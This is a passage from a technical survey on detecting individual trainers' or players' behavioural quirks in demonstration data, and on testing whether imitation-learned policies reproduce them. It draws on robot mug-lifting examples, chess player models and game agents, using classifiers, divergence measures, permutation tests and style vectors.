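G and H differ and E and F do not, but overall handle use alone suggests the opposite. Classifier accuracy doesn't distinguish the two pairs either. Given the mug's position and the grip, the best classifier for each pair names the right person 80% of the time from a single lift. For E and F, it uses only the mug's position, answering "E" whenever the mug is on the left.

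Changing the mix of positions in the test set separates the two cases:

| Test set | E or F | G or H |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in training | 80% | 80% |
| Half left and half right for everyone | 50% | 80% |
| 20% left for E and G, 80% left for F and H | 20% | 74% |

With matched positions, the E–F classifier does no better than guessing, and with reversed positions it does much worse than guessing. The G–H classifier loses little accuracy because it learned a difference in choices. A classifier can therefore lose some accuracy under a shift even when the quirk is real. A fall to chance is a warning that it may not have learned a real quirk, although the training situations may also have been too few or too unusual to learn from, as may have happened with Monaco.

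Matching layouts is easy when they are numbered, but a video-game screen almost never repeats exactly. Lin, Chiu and Wu (2021), in *An Unsupervised Video Game Playstyle Metric via State Discretization*, use a neural network to sort screens into a limited number of groups. They compare two players' actions only within groups that both players visited, leave out rarely visited groups, and average the differences. If the players share no group, the distance between them is undefined. Applied to the mugs, with the gap in handle use as the measure, this method gives a distance of 0 points between E and F and 60 between G and H. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the result depends heavily on the grouping. If a group called "left" included both near and far mugs, and one trainer got mostly far ones, the original problem would return inside the group.

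This separation can be hard to make in chess. McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained a second model using only moves from the 15th onwards. It identified 39% of players in a pool of 232, compared with 99% for the main model. They also split each player's games as White by whether the player opened with e4 (the king's pawn) or d4 (the queen's pawn). On average, the two groups of games from one player were as far apart as the games of different players.

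A player's preference for e4 is a real choice that a policy trained on their games could copy. But the opening also affects which positions arise after move 15. The 86% accuracy from later moves therefore does not show that two players would choose differently in the same middle-game position. *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) defines a player's style as a probability distribution over whole games, which deliberately includes both effects. This definition suits identification, but it does not specify where in the game the players differ.

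In robot demonstrations, too, later situations depend partly on earlier choices, such as which grip the trainer used. In a crossed design, this doesn't invalidate a comparison of whole demonstrations, because everyone starts from the same layouts and the same robot responds to a given command in the same way whoever sends it. If those conditions hold, any lasting difference between two people's demonstrations must come from a choice one of them made.

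### What a positive or negative result licenses

The classifier for the four mug trainers might score well above 25% on the new day, on new layouts and on both robots. Before accepting this as evidence that the trainers make different choices, one should train a second classifier on only the starting layout and the first camera image. In a crossed study, the second classifier should do no better than guessing. If it does better, the trainers can be identified from something such as the lighting or the camera angle.

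A positive result that passes that check supports the claim that these trainers act differently in comparable situations and that the difference lasted at least until the test day. It does not show that their methods succeed equally often, because clumsiness makes a trainer easy to recognise. It also does not identify the habit or show that a policy will reproduce it.

A negative result means that a particular classifier found no difference with the inputs and amount of data it had. The classifier should receive everything the policy will receive, since the policy could otherwise learn a habit that the test could not detect. Classifying demonstrations in batches also helps. In Zhang's study, comparing a match with ten earlier ones instead of one raised AUC from 0.923 to 0.982. However, batches strengthen the signal from shortcuts as well as from habits, so matching the demonstrations still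 matters.

One can measure how small a difference the test would detect by creating a known difference in the data. Trainer C made 66 lifts by the handle and 54 by the rim. One can assemble two artificial trainers from these, with 50 lifts each, so that one uses the handle 60% of the time and the other 40%, and match their mix of robots, days and layouts as closely as possible. If the classifier reliably separates such pairs but cannot separate two real trainers with as much data, any difference in the real trainers' grip preference is probably smaller than 20 percentage points. If it cannot separate the artificial pairs either, its failure to separate the real trainers is no reason to skip testing the policies.

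## Testing whether trained policies differ by trainer

Policies trained on two people's demonstrations may not differ in the same way the demonstrations do. Training may average out a person's habit, or the policy may lack the input that prompted the habit. Researchers therefore have to test the policies as well as the demonstrations to show that a policy has learned a trainer's quirk.

Such tests can support the claim that a policy predicts its own trainer's actions better than other policies do, or the separate claim that the policy behaves recognisably like its trainer when acting by itself. The evidence for the claim about prediction is strong, at least in chess, but there is much less evidence for the claim about behaviour.

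### Training policies that can be compared

The test needs several policies per trainer. Training starts from random weights and shuffles the data at random, so two policies trained on identical demonstrations will still differ somewhat. If A's policy lifts the mug by the handle in 90% of rollouts and C's does so in 70%, the gap is hard to interpret without knowing how much two policies trained on A's demonstrations can differ.

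A reasonable minimum is to split each trainer's demonstrations into two halves recorded on different days and train two policies on each half, using different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training). This gives four policies per trainer.

| Pair of policies | What can make them differ |
|---|---|
| Same trainer, same half | Luck in training |
| Same trainer, different halves | Luck in training, and which demonstrations or days the half contains |
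| Different trainers | All of the above, and the trainer |

The test should compare the distance between different trainers' policies with the distance between policies trained on different halves of one trainer's data. Using the distance between policies trained on the same half as the baseline would make the test too lenient, because any two sets of demonstrations, even from one person, can produce different policies.

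Reports of "five seeds" need careful reading for this reason. In their robot-hand study of what novices see, Yamaguchi and colleagues gave every network the same starting values, so their five seeds varied only the choice of 100 demonstrations. Their results therefore don't measure how much policies vary with random starting values. The selections also overlapped, since two random sets of 100 from a pool of 320 successes share about 31 demonstrations on average. This overlap makes the resulting policies more alike than policies trained on separate data would be.

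All the policies need the same architecture, inputs, training settings and number of demonstrations. If one trainer recorded 1,000 demonstrations and another 200, the larger set should be cut to 200, since the amount of data alone can change how closely a policy matches its trainer.

### A distance between two policies

The comparison starts with a fixed set of situations from demonstrations that none of the policies trained on. Each trainer should contribute equally, and situations that only one trainer reached are best left out, since the other trainers' policies would be extrapolating there.

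For each situation s, let π₁(a|s) and π₂(a|s) be the two policies' action probabilities and q(a|s) their average. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence is

JS = ½ Σ π₁(a|s) log₂[π₁(a|s)/q(a|s)] + ½ Σ π₂(a|s) log₂[π₂(a|s)/q(a|s)]

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two policies in a given situation is the average of two KL divergences, each measured from one policy's action probabilities to the mean of both policies' probabilities. Unlike KL divergence, it is the same in both directions and stays finite when one policy never takes an action that the other does. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies that never choose the same action. The distance between two policies is their average divergence over the fixed set of situations.

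At the moment of grasping the mug, a policy that uses the handle 90% of the time and one that uses it 20% of the time are 0.40 apart, while policies at 90% and 85% are only 0.004 apart. Averaging over a whole demonstration can make even the large difference look small. If the grip is undecided in only 20 of 500 frames and the policies agree in the rest, the average distance is 0.016. Reporting the distance separately for each phase of the task helps avoid this.

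*Perceptual Similarity for Measuring Decision-Making Style and Policy Diversity in Games* (Lin, 2024) gives some idea of how many situations a comparison needs. Its measures classified playstyles in two racing games and seven Atari games with over 90% accuracy, using fewer than 512 pairs of screen and action. Detecting subtler differences would require more pairs.

Robot commands are continuous, and many robot policies can only produce sample actions, not probabilities. One can sort the samples into bins and compute the JS divergence from the counts, using the same number of samples for every policy because small samples inflate the distance. Maximum mean discrepancy is an alternative that needs no bins. It compares how similar samples are within each source with how similar they are across the two sources. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Like Yourself*, use it to compare the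 driving styles of 50 people in a simulator. Each person drove four identical one-kilometre routes, two of them eight times and two of them twice, so the data allow comparisons within as well as between drivers.

### A permutation test for three trainers

Suppose three trainers each record demonstrations on four days, and engineers train one policy on each trainer's demonstrations from each day, with a new seed every time. The 12 policies form 66 pairs, of which 18 share a trainer and 48 do not. Say the average distance is 0.03 for pairs that share a trainer and 0.15 for the other pairs, a gap of 0.12.

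A permutation test checks how often a gap that large would arise if trainers made no difference. In that case the trainer labels would be arbitrary, and any division of the 12 policies into three groups of four would be as good as the true one. The test goes as follows:

1. List every way to divide the 12 policies into three groups of four. There are 495 ways to choose four policies, then 70 ways to choose four of the remaining eight, which makes 34,650. Each division appears six times in that count because the order of the groups does not matter, so there are 5,775 distinct divisions.
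2. For each division, compute the average distance between groups minus the average distance within groups.
3. Count the divisions whose gap is at least 0.12, including the true one, and divide by 5,775.

If only the true division reaches 0.12, the p-value is 1/5,775, or about 0.0002, the smallest possible with this design. If 115 divisions reach it, the p-value is 0.02.

The calculation treats the 12 policies as independent. Training two seeds on each half of a trainer's data would also give 12 policies, but two policies trained on the same half resemble each other regardless of the trainer. The test would then have to keep each such pair together and shuffle only the six halves. That leaves 15 possible groupings and a smallest p-value of 0.067, so the result could never reach the usual 0.05 threshold. Splitting each trainer's data into four separate quarters makes the test stronger, though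 each policy gets fewer demonstrations.

A small p-value means that at least one trainer's policies differ from the others, but does not identify which trainer. When two trainers with four policies each are compared, their eight policies can be divided into two equal groups in 35 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/35, or 0.029. Multiplying by three to correct for the three possible pairs of trainers raises this minimum to 0.086. With five policies per trainer, the corrected minimum would be 0.024.

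One can also train a classifier to predict a policy's trainer. In *How You Act Tells a Lot*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019) used a classifier to predict which environment a policy had been trained in. They trained several policies with different seeds in each environment, summarised each policy by the rewards it earned across all the environments, and tested the classifier on new policies. A classifier that predicts trainers must also be tested on new policies. If it had been trained on other rollouts of the same policy, it might rely on peculiarities of that policy's training run rather than on traits shared by the trainer's policies.

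### Four hundred models of chess players

The group that developed the chess embedding method described earlier also ran the largest test of single-trainer policies. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a separate model for each of 400 amateurs who had played at least 20,000 games on Lichess.

Maia is a set of nine networks that predict human moves, each trained on the games of many players at one skill level. The team fine-tuned the network for the strongest level by continuing its training on 80% of one player's games. Starting from a different Maia network made little difference, but starting from random values or keeping some layers fixed made the predictions clearly worse.

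On held-out games, the personal models predicted their players' moves 4 to 5 percentage points more often than the best-matched version of Maia. This comparison ignores the first ten plies (a ply is one move by one side), where players often repeat familiar openings. Additional players with shorter records showed how much the gain depends on data:

| Games played | Best-matched Maia | Personal model |
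|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

With 1,000 games, fine-tuning made the predictions worse, probably because the model overfitted the small sample. For players with more data, fine-tuning improved the predictions, and the gains lasted. Accuracy on games from December 2020, about a year after the typical training game, was slightly higher than on the ordinary test games.

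The team then ran all 400 models on a set of one player's games and named the player whose model predicted the most moves. Random guessing would be right 0.25% of the time.

| Games available | All moves | After ply 10 | After ply 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 47% | 11% |
| 30 | 94% | 81% | 26% |
| 100 | 98% | 95% | 55% |

Openings evidently help a great deal, but the models also identify players in positions that were not in the training games. By ply 30, only 0.02% of positions had appeared in those games. Skill does not explain the result either. A simpler classifier, given only how much each move worsened the player's position, was right at most 1.4% of the time.

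When McIlroy-Young and colleagues used only blunders, meaning moves that lowered the estimated chance of winning by more than 10%, identification accuracy from 100 games rose slightly, from 98.3% to 98.9%. A recurring blunder is a personal habit that a model can learn, but it fails the equal-success test, so part of what the models learned is not a quirk as defined here.

Some of the models' advantage may also come from having trained on the kinds of position their own players tend to reach, since each model was tested on its own player's games. The models did worse than Maia on other people's games, but either unfamiliar positions or differences in the players' choices could explain that. A stricter test would score several players' models only in positions that all of those players reach.

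### How many decisions a comparison needs

A gain of a few percentage points in prediction accuracy can be enough to identify one person among 400, because the evidence adds up over many moves. McIlroy-Young and colleagues derived a bound on how many moves are enough. They assume that each wrong model predicts a move correctly with probability p, where p ≥ 0.5, and that the right model does so with probability p(1 + ε). For example, if the wrong models get 50% of moves right and the right model gets 55%, ε is 0.1.

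Over m moves, the expected scores are pm and pm(1 + ε). The right model wins if it finishes above the halfway mark, pm(1 + ε/2), and every other model finishes below it. If moves are independent, a standard inequality (the Chernoff bound) limits the chance that any one model ends up on the wrong side to about e^(−ε²m/24). With n models, the total chance of a mistake is at most n times that. Requiring this to be less than δ and solving for m gives

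m > (24/ε²) × [ln n + ln(1/δ)]

For 400 players, ε = 0.1 and a 10% chance of error, the bound is 2,400 × (5.99 + 2.30), or about 19,900 moves. (The paper prints ln(100) in this example where it should have ln(10). ln(100) would give about 25,400, not the reported "fewer than 20,000".) For two trainers and a 5% chance of error, the bound is about 8,900.

Halving ε quadruples the number of moves needed, but adding trainers makes little difference because that number grows only logarithmically with n. *Chess Signatures of Play* similarly derives that the error in estimating a player's style shrinks with the square root of the number of games.

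The bound guarantees success but is far above the minimum. If the two models' correct predictions are independent, a normal approximation gives a requirement of about 540 decisions for two trainers, instead of 8,900, and about 2,400 moves for 400 players. The estimate for 400 players fits the chess results better than the bound does, since 100 games contain perhaps 3,000 to 4,000 moves by one player and were enough for 95% accuracy after ply 10.

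Robot data need a further correction because successive frames are not independent. A 25-second demonstration has 500 frames, but the arm barely moves from one to the next, so a policy that predicts one frame correctly will usually predict the next correctly too. If the correlation between successive frames is ρ and decays geometrically with the distance between frames, m frames carry about as much information as m(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.98, the 500 frames are equivalent to about five independent frames. Meeting the bound of 8,900 therefore takes nearly 1,800 demonstrations, rather than the 18 that would be enough if frames were independent. Even the less cautious figure of 540 decisions takes about 110 demonstrations.

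Counting choices is often more sensible than counting frames. Each mug lift involves one choice of grip, and a few lifts are enough to detect a strong preference. Suppose A's model always predicts the handle and B's always predicts the rim. If A uses the handle 90% of the time, there is a 99.8% chance that A's model will predict more of A's next ten grips correctly than B's model will. If B uses the handle 20% of the time, B's model has a 97% chance of being ahead after ten of B's lifts. For subtler habits, error bars should come from resampling whole demonstrations, or whole days if there are enough of them, rather than single frames.

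### From predicting a trainer to acting like one

The chess study tested how well models predicted players' moves in human games. The human's actual move always determined the next position, so the model never had to continue from a move of its own. A model can also predict a player better than other models do and still often be wrong. Even the best group of personal models missed 42% of their players' moves.

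Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, examined the moves that models chose. They fine-tuned a later version of Maia to 16 chess champions and had it make one move in each position from a champion's held-out games. They sorted the moves into a grid by the board positions before and after each move, and computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence between sets of moves.

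| Comparison | JS divergence |
|---|---|
| A champion's games with the same champion's other games | 0.046 on average, 0.069 at most |
| One champion's games with another's | 0.101 at least |
| Shared model's moves with the champion's games | 0.159 on average |
| Fine-tuned model's moves with its own champion's games | 0.141 on average |

Fine-tuning brought the models closer to their champions, but the average distance between a model and its champion was still greater than the distance between the two most similar champions. Part of this distance may arise because the models always played their most probable move, so they never played the less common choices they had learned.

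Adding a search through possible continuations lowered the average to 0.101, but the share of moves matching the champion's fell from 45.5% to 26.3%. Sogliuzzo and colleagues caution that the search may simply have smoothed the distribution of moves. They compared each model only with its own champion, not with the other 15, so their results do not show whether a model trained on Tal's games plays more like Tal than like Petrosian.

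In the most direct test in chess, models played entire games. For *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one small model for each of ten current or recent grandmasters, on about 1,200 to 11,000 games each. The prediction results were similar to those for amateurs. In positions from a grandmaster's held-out games, his own model predicted 48.3% of moves on average, compared with 46.6% for the other nine models. Only the model for the grandmaster with the fewest games did no better than the others.

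The ten models then played against a chess program. A separate classifier, trained on 1,000 real games per grandmaster, predicted whose model was playing. The correct name was among its top five guesses 72% of the time, compared with 80% for real games by the grandmasters. Picking five of the ten names at random would include the correct one 50% of the time.

This is modest evidence that the models' own play resembles that of their grandmasters. The classifier was unreliable even on real games, so Frisoni and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. With only ten models, a few chance resemblances could noticeably raise the average, however many games each model plays. Openings may also explain much of the result, since a model that has learned a grandmaster's favourite first moves will lead the game into positions typical of him.

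Studies of body movement provide similar evidence. In *Robo-Saber*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a model that plays Beat Saber, a virtual-reality game in which players cut approaching blocks with two swords. One shared model generates the movements of the headset and hand controllers, and it can follow short recordings of a particular player as examples. A classifier trained on real recordings recognised the intended player significantly more often when the model had received that player's examples, and more often with five examples than with one. Neither the players nor the game levels had appeared in the model's training data.

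Kim and colleagues adjusted all recordings to the same body height, so players could not be recognised by their height. Skill may still explain part of the recognition, because the model's scores correlated with those of the players it imitated (0.79). The study also used a shared model that follows examples, so it does not show that separate policies, each trained by a single trainer, would be as recognisable.

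The clearest cases involve habits that researchers knew about beforehand. In *Policy Improvement with Style-Specific Demonstrations* (2025), agents learned to cross random mazes from a mixture of demonstrations and rewards. One agent's demonstrator favoured right turns and another's favoured left, and each agent kept its demonstrator's bias when it moved on its own. Turning preferences are easy to see and come up often in a maze, so this result may not carry over to the subtler habits of a person steering a robot arm.

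### How differences grow or vanish when a policy acts

The way a policy turns probabilities into actions can create or remove a difference between policies. If one policy gives the handle a probability of 55%, another gives it 45%, and both always take their most probable action, the first will use the handle every time and the second never will. Two policies at 90% and 60% will both use it every time, which hides a real difference. Rollouts should choose actions the same way the policy will in actual use. If that method doesn't sample actions, repeating the rollouts with sampling is worthwhile.

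Small differences also accumulate over a run. If two policies would choose differently in 1% of steps, and these disagreements are independent, more than 99% of 500-step runs will contain at least one. When both arms are heading for the same handle, the next few commands usually correct a slight difference in path, but near the edge of a table that difference can decide whether the mug falls. Löckel, Peters and van Vliet (2020), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Imitating Human Race Driver Behavior*, note that in racing, small differences in steering or braking can send the car far off its path or make it lose control. A large gap between rollouts may therefore start from a tiny difference in habits, or from none if the two policies merely made different errors.

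Differences can also fade during a run. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) tested a policy trained on four types of simulated driver, including aggressive and passive ones. The policy's driving differed by type for about ten seconds, then drifted towards the average as small errors built up. Even the early differences may have had little to do with style, since the policy tended to keep each run's starting speed.

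A rollout test therefore needs identical starts and runs long enough to cover the whole task. For the mugs, a suitable procedure is this:

1. Run every policy the same number of times from each of the 20 numbered layouts, on the same robot and in shuffled order.
2. Record the outcome and the same measurements as for the demonstrations, such as grip, path and time.
3. Repeat the permutation test with distances between rollouts in place of distances between action probabilities.
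4. Give the rollouts to a classifier that has trained only on human demonstrations, and check whether it names the right trainer.

The permutation test can show that the trainers' policies behave differently, and the classifier can link each policy's behaviour to a particular person. But policies often move more smoothly than people do, so the classifier may attribute every rollout to the smoothest trainer. To check for this, it should also label rollouts from a policy trained on everyone's data. If it attributes those to trainer A too, then attributing the rollouts of A's own policy to A is only weak evidence that the policy learned A's quirks.

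The measure used to judge a policy should also be independent of its training. In the driving benchmark, Dong and colleagues use the same model of driving style to fine-tune a policy towards one person and to evaluate the result. The policy could then learn to score higher on that model without becoming more recognisable in other ways.

### Reporting a null result

If the test finds no difference between two trainers' policies, the report should state the smallest difference the test could have detected. That depends more on the number of policies than on the number of rollouts.

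Suppose policies trained on separate parts of one trainer's data vary in handle use with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, and true handle use is near 50%. The table gives the smallest difference between two trainers that a standard t-test at the 0.05 level would detect in 80% of such experiments.

| Policies per trainer | Rollouts per policy | Rollouts per trainer | Detectable difference |
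|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 22 points |
| 4 | 500 | 2,000 | 15 points |
| 8 | 50 | 400 | 14 points |

Doubling the number of policies helps slightly more than running each policy ten times as often, and it takes a fifth as many rollouts. This is because extra rollouts only measure the same four policies more precisely and cannot show how another policy would have behaved.

Trainers C and D used the handle in 55% and 50% of their demonstrations. For their policies, the smallest of these experiments might find a difference of 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −11 to 21. A fair report would say that the policies' handle use probably differs by no more than about 20 points. It would add that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 22 points but could easily have missed the 5-point difference seen in the demonstrations, so the result does not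 show that the policies are the same. The experiment also measured only grip, so the policies may still differ in speed or path.

Two controls make a null result easier to trust. The first uses the pair of artificial trainers made from C's lifts, one with 60% handle use and the other with 40%. If policies trained on this pair are also indistinguishable, the procedure cannot detect a 20-point difference in handle use with that much data. The second mixes all the trainers' demonstrations and randomly splits them into equal sets, as Frisoni and colleagues did with grandmasters' games when testing a model that combined several players. Policies trained on these sets should differ only by chance. If they often differ by more than that, the test gives false positives.

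It also helps to check whether the policies had enough data to learn their trainers' quirks. A null result from policies like the chess models trained on 1,000 games would mostly be due to too little data. If a single-trainer policy predicts its own trainer's held-out demonstrations no better than a pooled policy does, collecting more demonstrations will probably help more than running more rollouts.

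## Describing a quirk in terms people can check

A program can tell two trainers apart even when no one can say what they do differently. Some learned habits are easy to name. For example, the next section describes a shirt-folding policy that flattens shirts again. Other habits consist of many small tendencies with no common theme.

Suppose trainers J and K face 100 kinds of situation, each with two equally good options. In every kind, J picks a certain option 52% of the time and K picks it 48% of the time, but the option J favours varies from kind to kind without any pattern. Over 2,500 independent decisions, 25 of each kind, J picks the option J favours about 1,300 times, and K picks it about 1,200 times. A program that has learned J's preferences can count these choices and identify the trainer correctly about 98% of the time by guessing J when the count is above 1,250 and K otherwise.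 Someone studying a single kind of situation would see a split of about 13 to 12, which is too close to distinguish from chance. No summary such as "J prefers the left" would be true overall, because J's preferences follow no pattern across situations.

A description can also be true of a trainer without distinguishing them from other trainers. Frisoni and colleagues separate playing style in chess, a broad category such as "attacking" or "positional", from the identity of a particular player. Many players are "attacking", so the word could at most be part of a description of one person's quirk.

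### From a difference to a prediction

Getting from a detected difference to a description that others can check takes four steps:

1. Choose measures with plain meanings, so that two people working separately from the same recording would get the same number.
2. Compute them in situations that all the trainers or policies face.
3. State the quirk as a prediction, with the situations, the comparison and the size of the difference.
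4. Test the prediction on new rollouts, preferably from newly trained policies.

For the mugs, the measures might be these:

| Measure | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Handle use | Share of lifts in which the fingers close on the handle |
| Hovering | Seconds the gripper spends within 5 cm of the mug before touching it |
| Carrying height | Highest point of the mug above the table |
| Regrasping | Share of runs in which the gripper opens and closes again before the lift |

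The table leaves out "careful" because people would disagree about which runs were careful. If trainer A hovers for 1.2 seconds and trainer B for 0.4, A may be careful, or may have trouble judging depth on the screen. People can measure the hovering without agreeing on its cause.

Chess offers good examples of plain measures. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a model to play in a style requested in ordinary language, then counted early queen trades, pawn moves and queenside castling to check whether its play matched the request. One request raised queenside castling from 13% to 94% of games against the chess program Stockfish. In games against a second model, Badanin had the styled model play each opening from both sides and counted only its moves after the opening.

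A fourth measure, the drop in playing strength when the model was asked to attack at all costs, worked less well. Badanin calls it unreliable because a model that attacks as asked and one that simply plays badly both lose strength.

A prediction about the mug trainers could read: "From the 20 numbered layouts on robot 1, new policies trained on A's demonstrations will use the handle in at least 70% of rollouts, and new policies trained on B's will use it in at most 40%." The prediction fails if either part is false. The test needs new policies because the prediction was based on the old ones, and the difference between those may be partly due to chance in training.

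### A style vector for each player

In *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025) made the largest attempt to link recognition with description. They represented each of 47,864 chess players by a style vector of 256 numbers, which makes a shared model play like that person.

They began with a network trained to predict the moves of all the players, froze it, and added adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. A layer of the frozen network multiplies its input x by a table of weights W₀. An adapter adds a correction built from two much thinner tables, A and B:

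output = (W₀ + ABᵀ)x

All players share a set of 32 adapters. A player's style vector sets how they are mixed, so the player's own A is the weighted sum α₁A₁ + … + α₃₂A₃₂, and likewise for B. The weights α are positive and add to 1. The model splits each adapter into eight parts and mixes each part separately, which gives 32 × 8 = 256 weights per player.

Training adjusts the adapters on everyone's games and each style vector only on its own player's games. The adapters can therefore capture habits that many players share, while each vector specifies how one player combines them. To add a new player, the researchers freeze the adapters too and train only the 256 numbers in that player's vector.

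To identify a player, the researchers learned a new vector from 100 of that player's games and found the stored vector closest to it in direction. They did the same for Rocket League, a video game in which players drive cars to play football.

| Test | Players to identify | Candidates | Correct | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, players in the training data | 10,000 | 47,864 | 94.4% | 0.002% |
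| Chess, new players | 10,000 | 10,000 | 87.6% | 0.01% |
| Rocket League | 1,000 | 2,000 | 86.7% | 0.05% |

Kang and Narasimhan point out that a model can predict actions well without distinguishing individuals, so it matters that the style vectors also improved prediction. With them, accuracy rose from 54.4% to 59.0% for chess moves and from 53.1% to 56.1% for Rocket League actions.

Omi and colleagues then checked whether a vector reflects something stable about its player. They split each of 50 players' games into separate parts, 50 for chess and 20 for Rocket League, and learned a vector from each part. Vectors from the same player were far more similar than vectors from different players. Every part covered a wide range of dates, opponents and sessions, so one unusual session cannot explain the similarity. But because the parts were not divided by date, the check does not show that a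 player's style stays the same from year to year.

In another check, they merged two players' games and learned a single vector from the mixture. It was close to the average of the two players' own vectors and unlike those of players in general. This suggests that a vector between two players' vectors represents a style of play between theirs. So if a dataset puts two people's demonstrations under one label, the resulting vector may look like that of an ordinary third person.

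The chess figures come from whole games, so favourite openings may again account for much of the accuracy. Omi and colleagues suggest learning separate vectors for the opening, middle game and endgame.

### Reading a style vector with chess-engine concepts

The 256 numbers in each vector have no names, so Omi and colleagues described what the vectors do using formulas that programmers had written by hand for Stockfish. These formulas score a position for concepts such as king danger (how exposed a king is to attack), use of the two bishops, and imbalance in material. The researchers gave the model one player's vector, had it choose a move in each of a fixed set of positions, and calculated how much the move changed each score. The average change in a score shows how much weight the player's model gives to that concept.

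Five randomly chosen players had visibly different profiles over 131,072 positions. The positions were the same for every model, so the differences must come from the models' choices. Anyone with the formulas can recompute the scores, though it helps to check what a formula counts before relying on its name.

The profiles describe models of the players. Computing the same scores from each person's own moves in held-out games would show whether the person shares the model's trait.

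### What steering adds

The profiles show that certain vectors go together with certain traits. Omi and colleagues went further and changed the vectors, a technique they call style steering:

1. Find the players whose models score more than two standard deviations above average on a trait.
2. Average their style vectors.
3. Subtract the average vector of all players. The result is a direction.
4. Add this direction to another player's vector and run the model again.

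Suppose each player's vector has only two numbers. If players with high king danger average (0.5, 0.4) and all players average (0.2, 0.5), the direction is the difference, (0.3, −0.1). Adding it to a player at (0.1, 0.7) gives (0.4, 0.6).

The team computed one direction for king danger and one for use of the bishop pair, then added each separately to the vectors of 2,000 random players. Each direction increased its own trait and changed the other traits only modestly.

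A correlation between vectors and king danger could arise because both depend on something else, such as a player's rating. The steering experiment gives the same model the same positions and changes only the vector, so the vector must have caused any change in the moves. This is better evidence than the correlation that the direction controls the trait in the model. It does not explain why a person plays that way or show that the trait is what makes them recognisable.

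The direction may also encode other things the selected players share, such as skill, which the vectors clearly capture. When the researchers gradually moved weaker players' vectors towards those of stronger players, the win rate against the stronger player rose roughly linearly to about half. Two controls would help. Adding a random direction of the same length should barely affect the trait, and subtracting the original direction should reduce it.

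Steering could also test whether a description accounts for a detected difference. Suppose a classifier recognises rollouts from trainer A's model, and the proposed explanation is how often the model uses the handle. One can steer the model until it uses the handle as often as the average trainer's model does. If the classifier still attributes the rollouts to A, it is using some other difference to identify them.

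*Generating Personas for Games with Multimodal Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ahlberg, Sestini and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy that learned three predefined styles of moving through a game (jumping, zigzagging and sidestepping) from human demonstrations, with an input number for each style. As the researchers varied the inputs, each one correlated with its own action at 0.62 to 0.65 and negatively with the other two. Because the researchers set the inputs themselves, these correlations reflect the inputs' effect on the policy's behavior. But the demonstrators performed the styles deliberately, so it was obvious what to measure, whereas nobody has a list of a trainer's natural habits.

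### Labels chosen after watching

*Behavioural Cloning in VizDoom*, an older study by Spick, Bradley and colleagues (2024), shows how people usually arrive at such descriptions. The researchers recorded ten people in 41 matches of the shooting game Doom 2 and trained separate agents on three of the players. They mapped where each person and agent spent time, counted kills, damage and deaths, and then called the agents safe, aggressive and balanced.

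| Label | Person's kills | Person's deaths | Agent's kills | Agent's damage | Agent's deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 15.1 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 1,134 | 7.6 |
| Aggressive | 20.1 | 11.1 | 9.2 | 1,294 | 10.9 |
| Balanced | 15.8 | 12.9 | 9.3 | 1,200 | 10.2 |

The label "safe" fits reasonably well, because the person and the agent it describes each had the fewest deaths of the three, and both tended to avoid the dangerous centre of the map. The other two labels are harder to defend. The "balanced" agent made slightly more kills than the "aggressive" one and died only slightly less often, and the person it learned from died the most. Only one agent was trained per person, so a second training run might have swapped the labels.

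The maps can also mislead, because some of the areas where the agents spent most time were walls they had got stuck against, which isn't evidence of their trainers' habits. Spick and colleagues also compared the speed, acceleration and jerk of camera movements. On speed, the imitation agents were much closer to people (a distance of 0.021) than reinforcement learning agents were (0.141). This comparison treated people as one group, so it doesn't show whether each agent moved like its own trainer.

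One could still turn "aggressive" into a prediction, for example that new agents trained on the "aggressive" person's demonstrations will spend more of their time in the centre than those trained on the "safe" person's.

### Asking players to recognise themselves

Another approach is to ask the trainers. In *Mirror Mode in Fire Emblem*, Smid, van der Putten and Plaat (2025) built a simplified version of a turn-based strategy game in which the computer's team learns from a player's recorded games. Training combined imitation with rewards for playing well. In the player tests, described in the paper's 2026 version, twelve experienced players first played five rounds against an opponent that followed fixed rules. Six later faced an agent trained on their own play, and the other six faced one trained on somebody else's.

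The agents moved roughly as much as their trainers did, and three matched them closely, but the agents rarely attacked and did not reproduce their trainers' attacking play. Players who faced their own agents still reported recognising themselves. One wrote, "The enemy was staying back more, as I did", and another noticed their own habit of leaving the magic unit unprotected.

The comparison group's comments make these less convincing. One member wrote that the enemy "Used the strategy I used in the first 5 rounds", although the enemy agent had learned from another person. Several others also noticed the enemy retreating. Most of the agents apparently retreated, perhaps because they had not trained long enough to learn to attack. The enemy team also had the same types of unit as the player's team, which could by itself suggest a resemblance.

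A blind test would be more informative. Each of the six players would face all six agents in random order and pick the one trained on their own play. If everyone guessed at random, there would be about a 6% chance of three or more correct picks and less than a 1% chance of four or more.

### How readable behaviour is to outsiders

*One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (Hong, 2026) includes a test of outside readers. Hong designed the reinforcement learning objective to make a policy act out short descriptions of a personality and occupation, and to make its behaviour traceable to those descriptions. The characters did not learn from human trainers, so the results are evidence only about how readable behaviour is.

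Thirty people saw sequences of action labels and chose which of two descriptions had produced each one. They were right in 612 of 900 choices (68%), compared with 50% for guessing. The average hides large differences between the 30 sequences:

| Share of readers who were right | Sequences |
|---|---|
| 80% or more | 15 |
| 70–79% | 2 |
| 40–69% | 8 |
| Under 40% | 5 |

Most readers agreed on the wrong description for the five sequences in the bottom row, so agreement among observers is weak evidence that they have identified a trainer's habit correctly.

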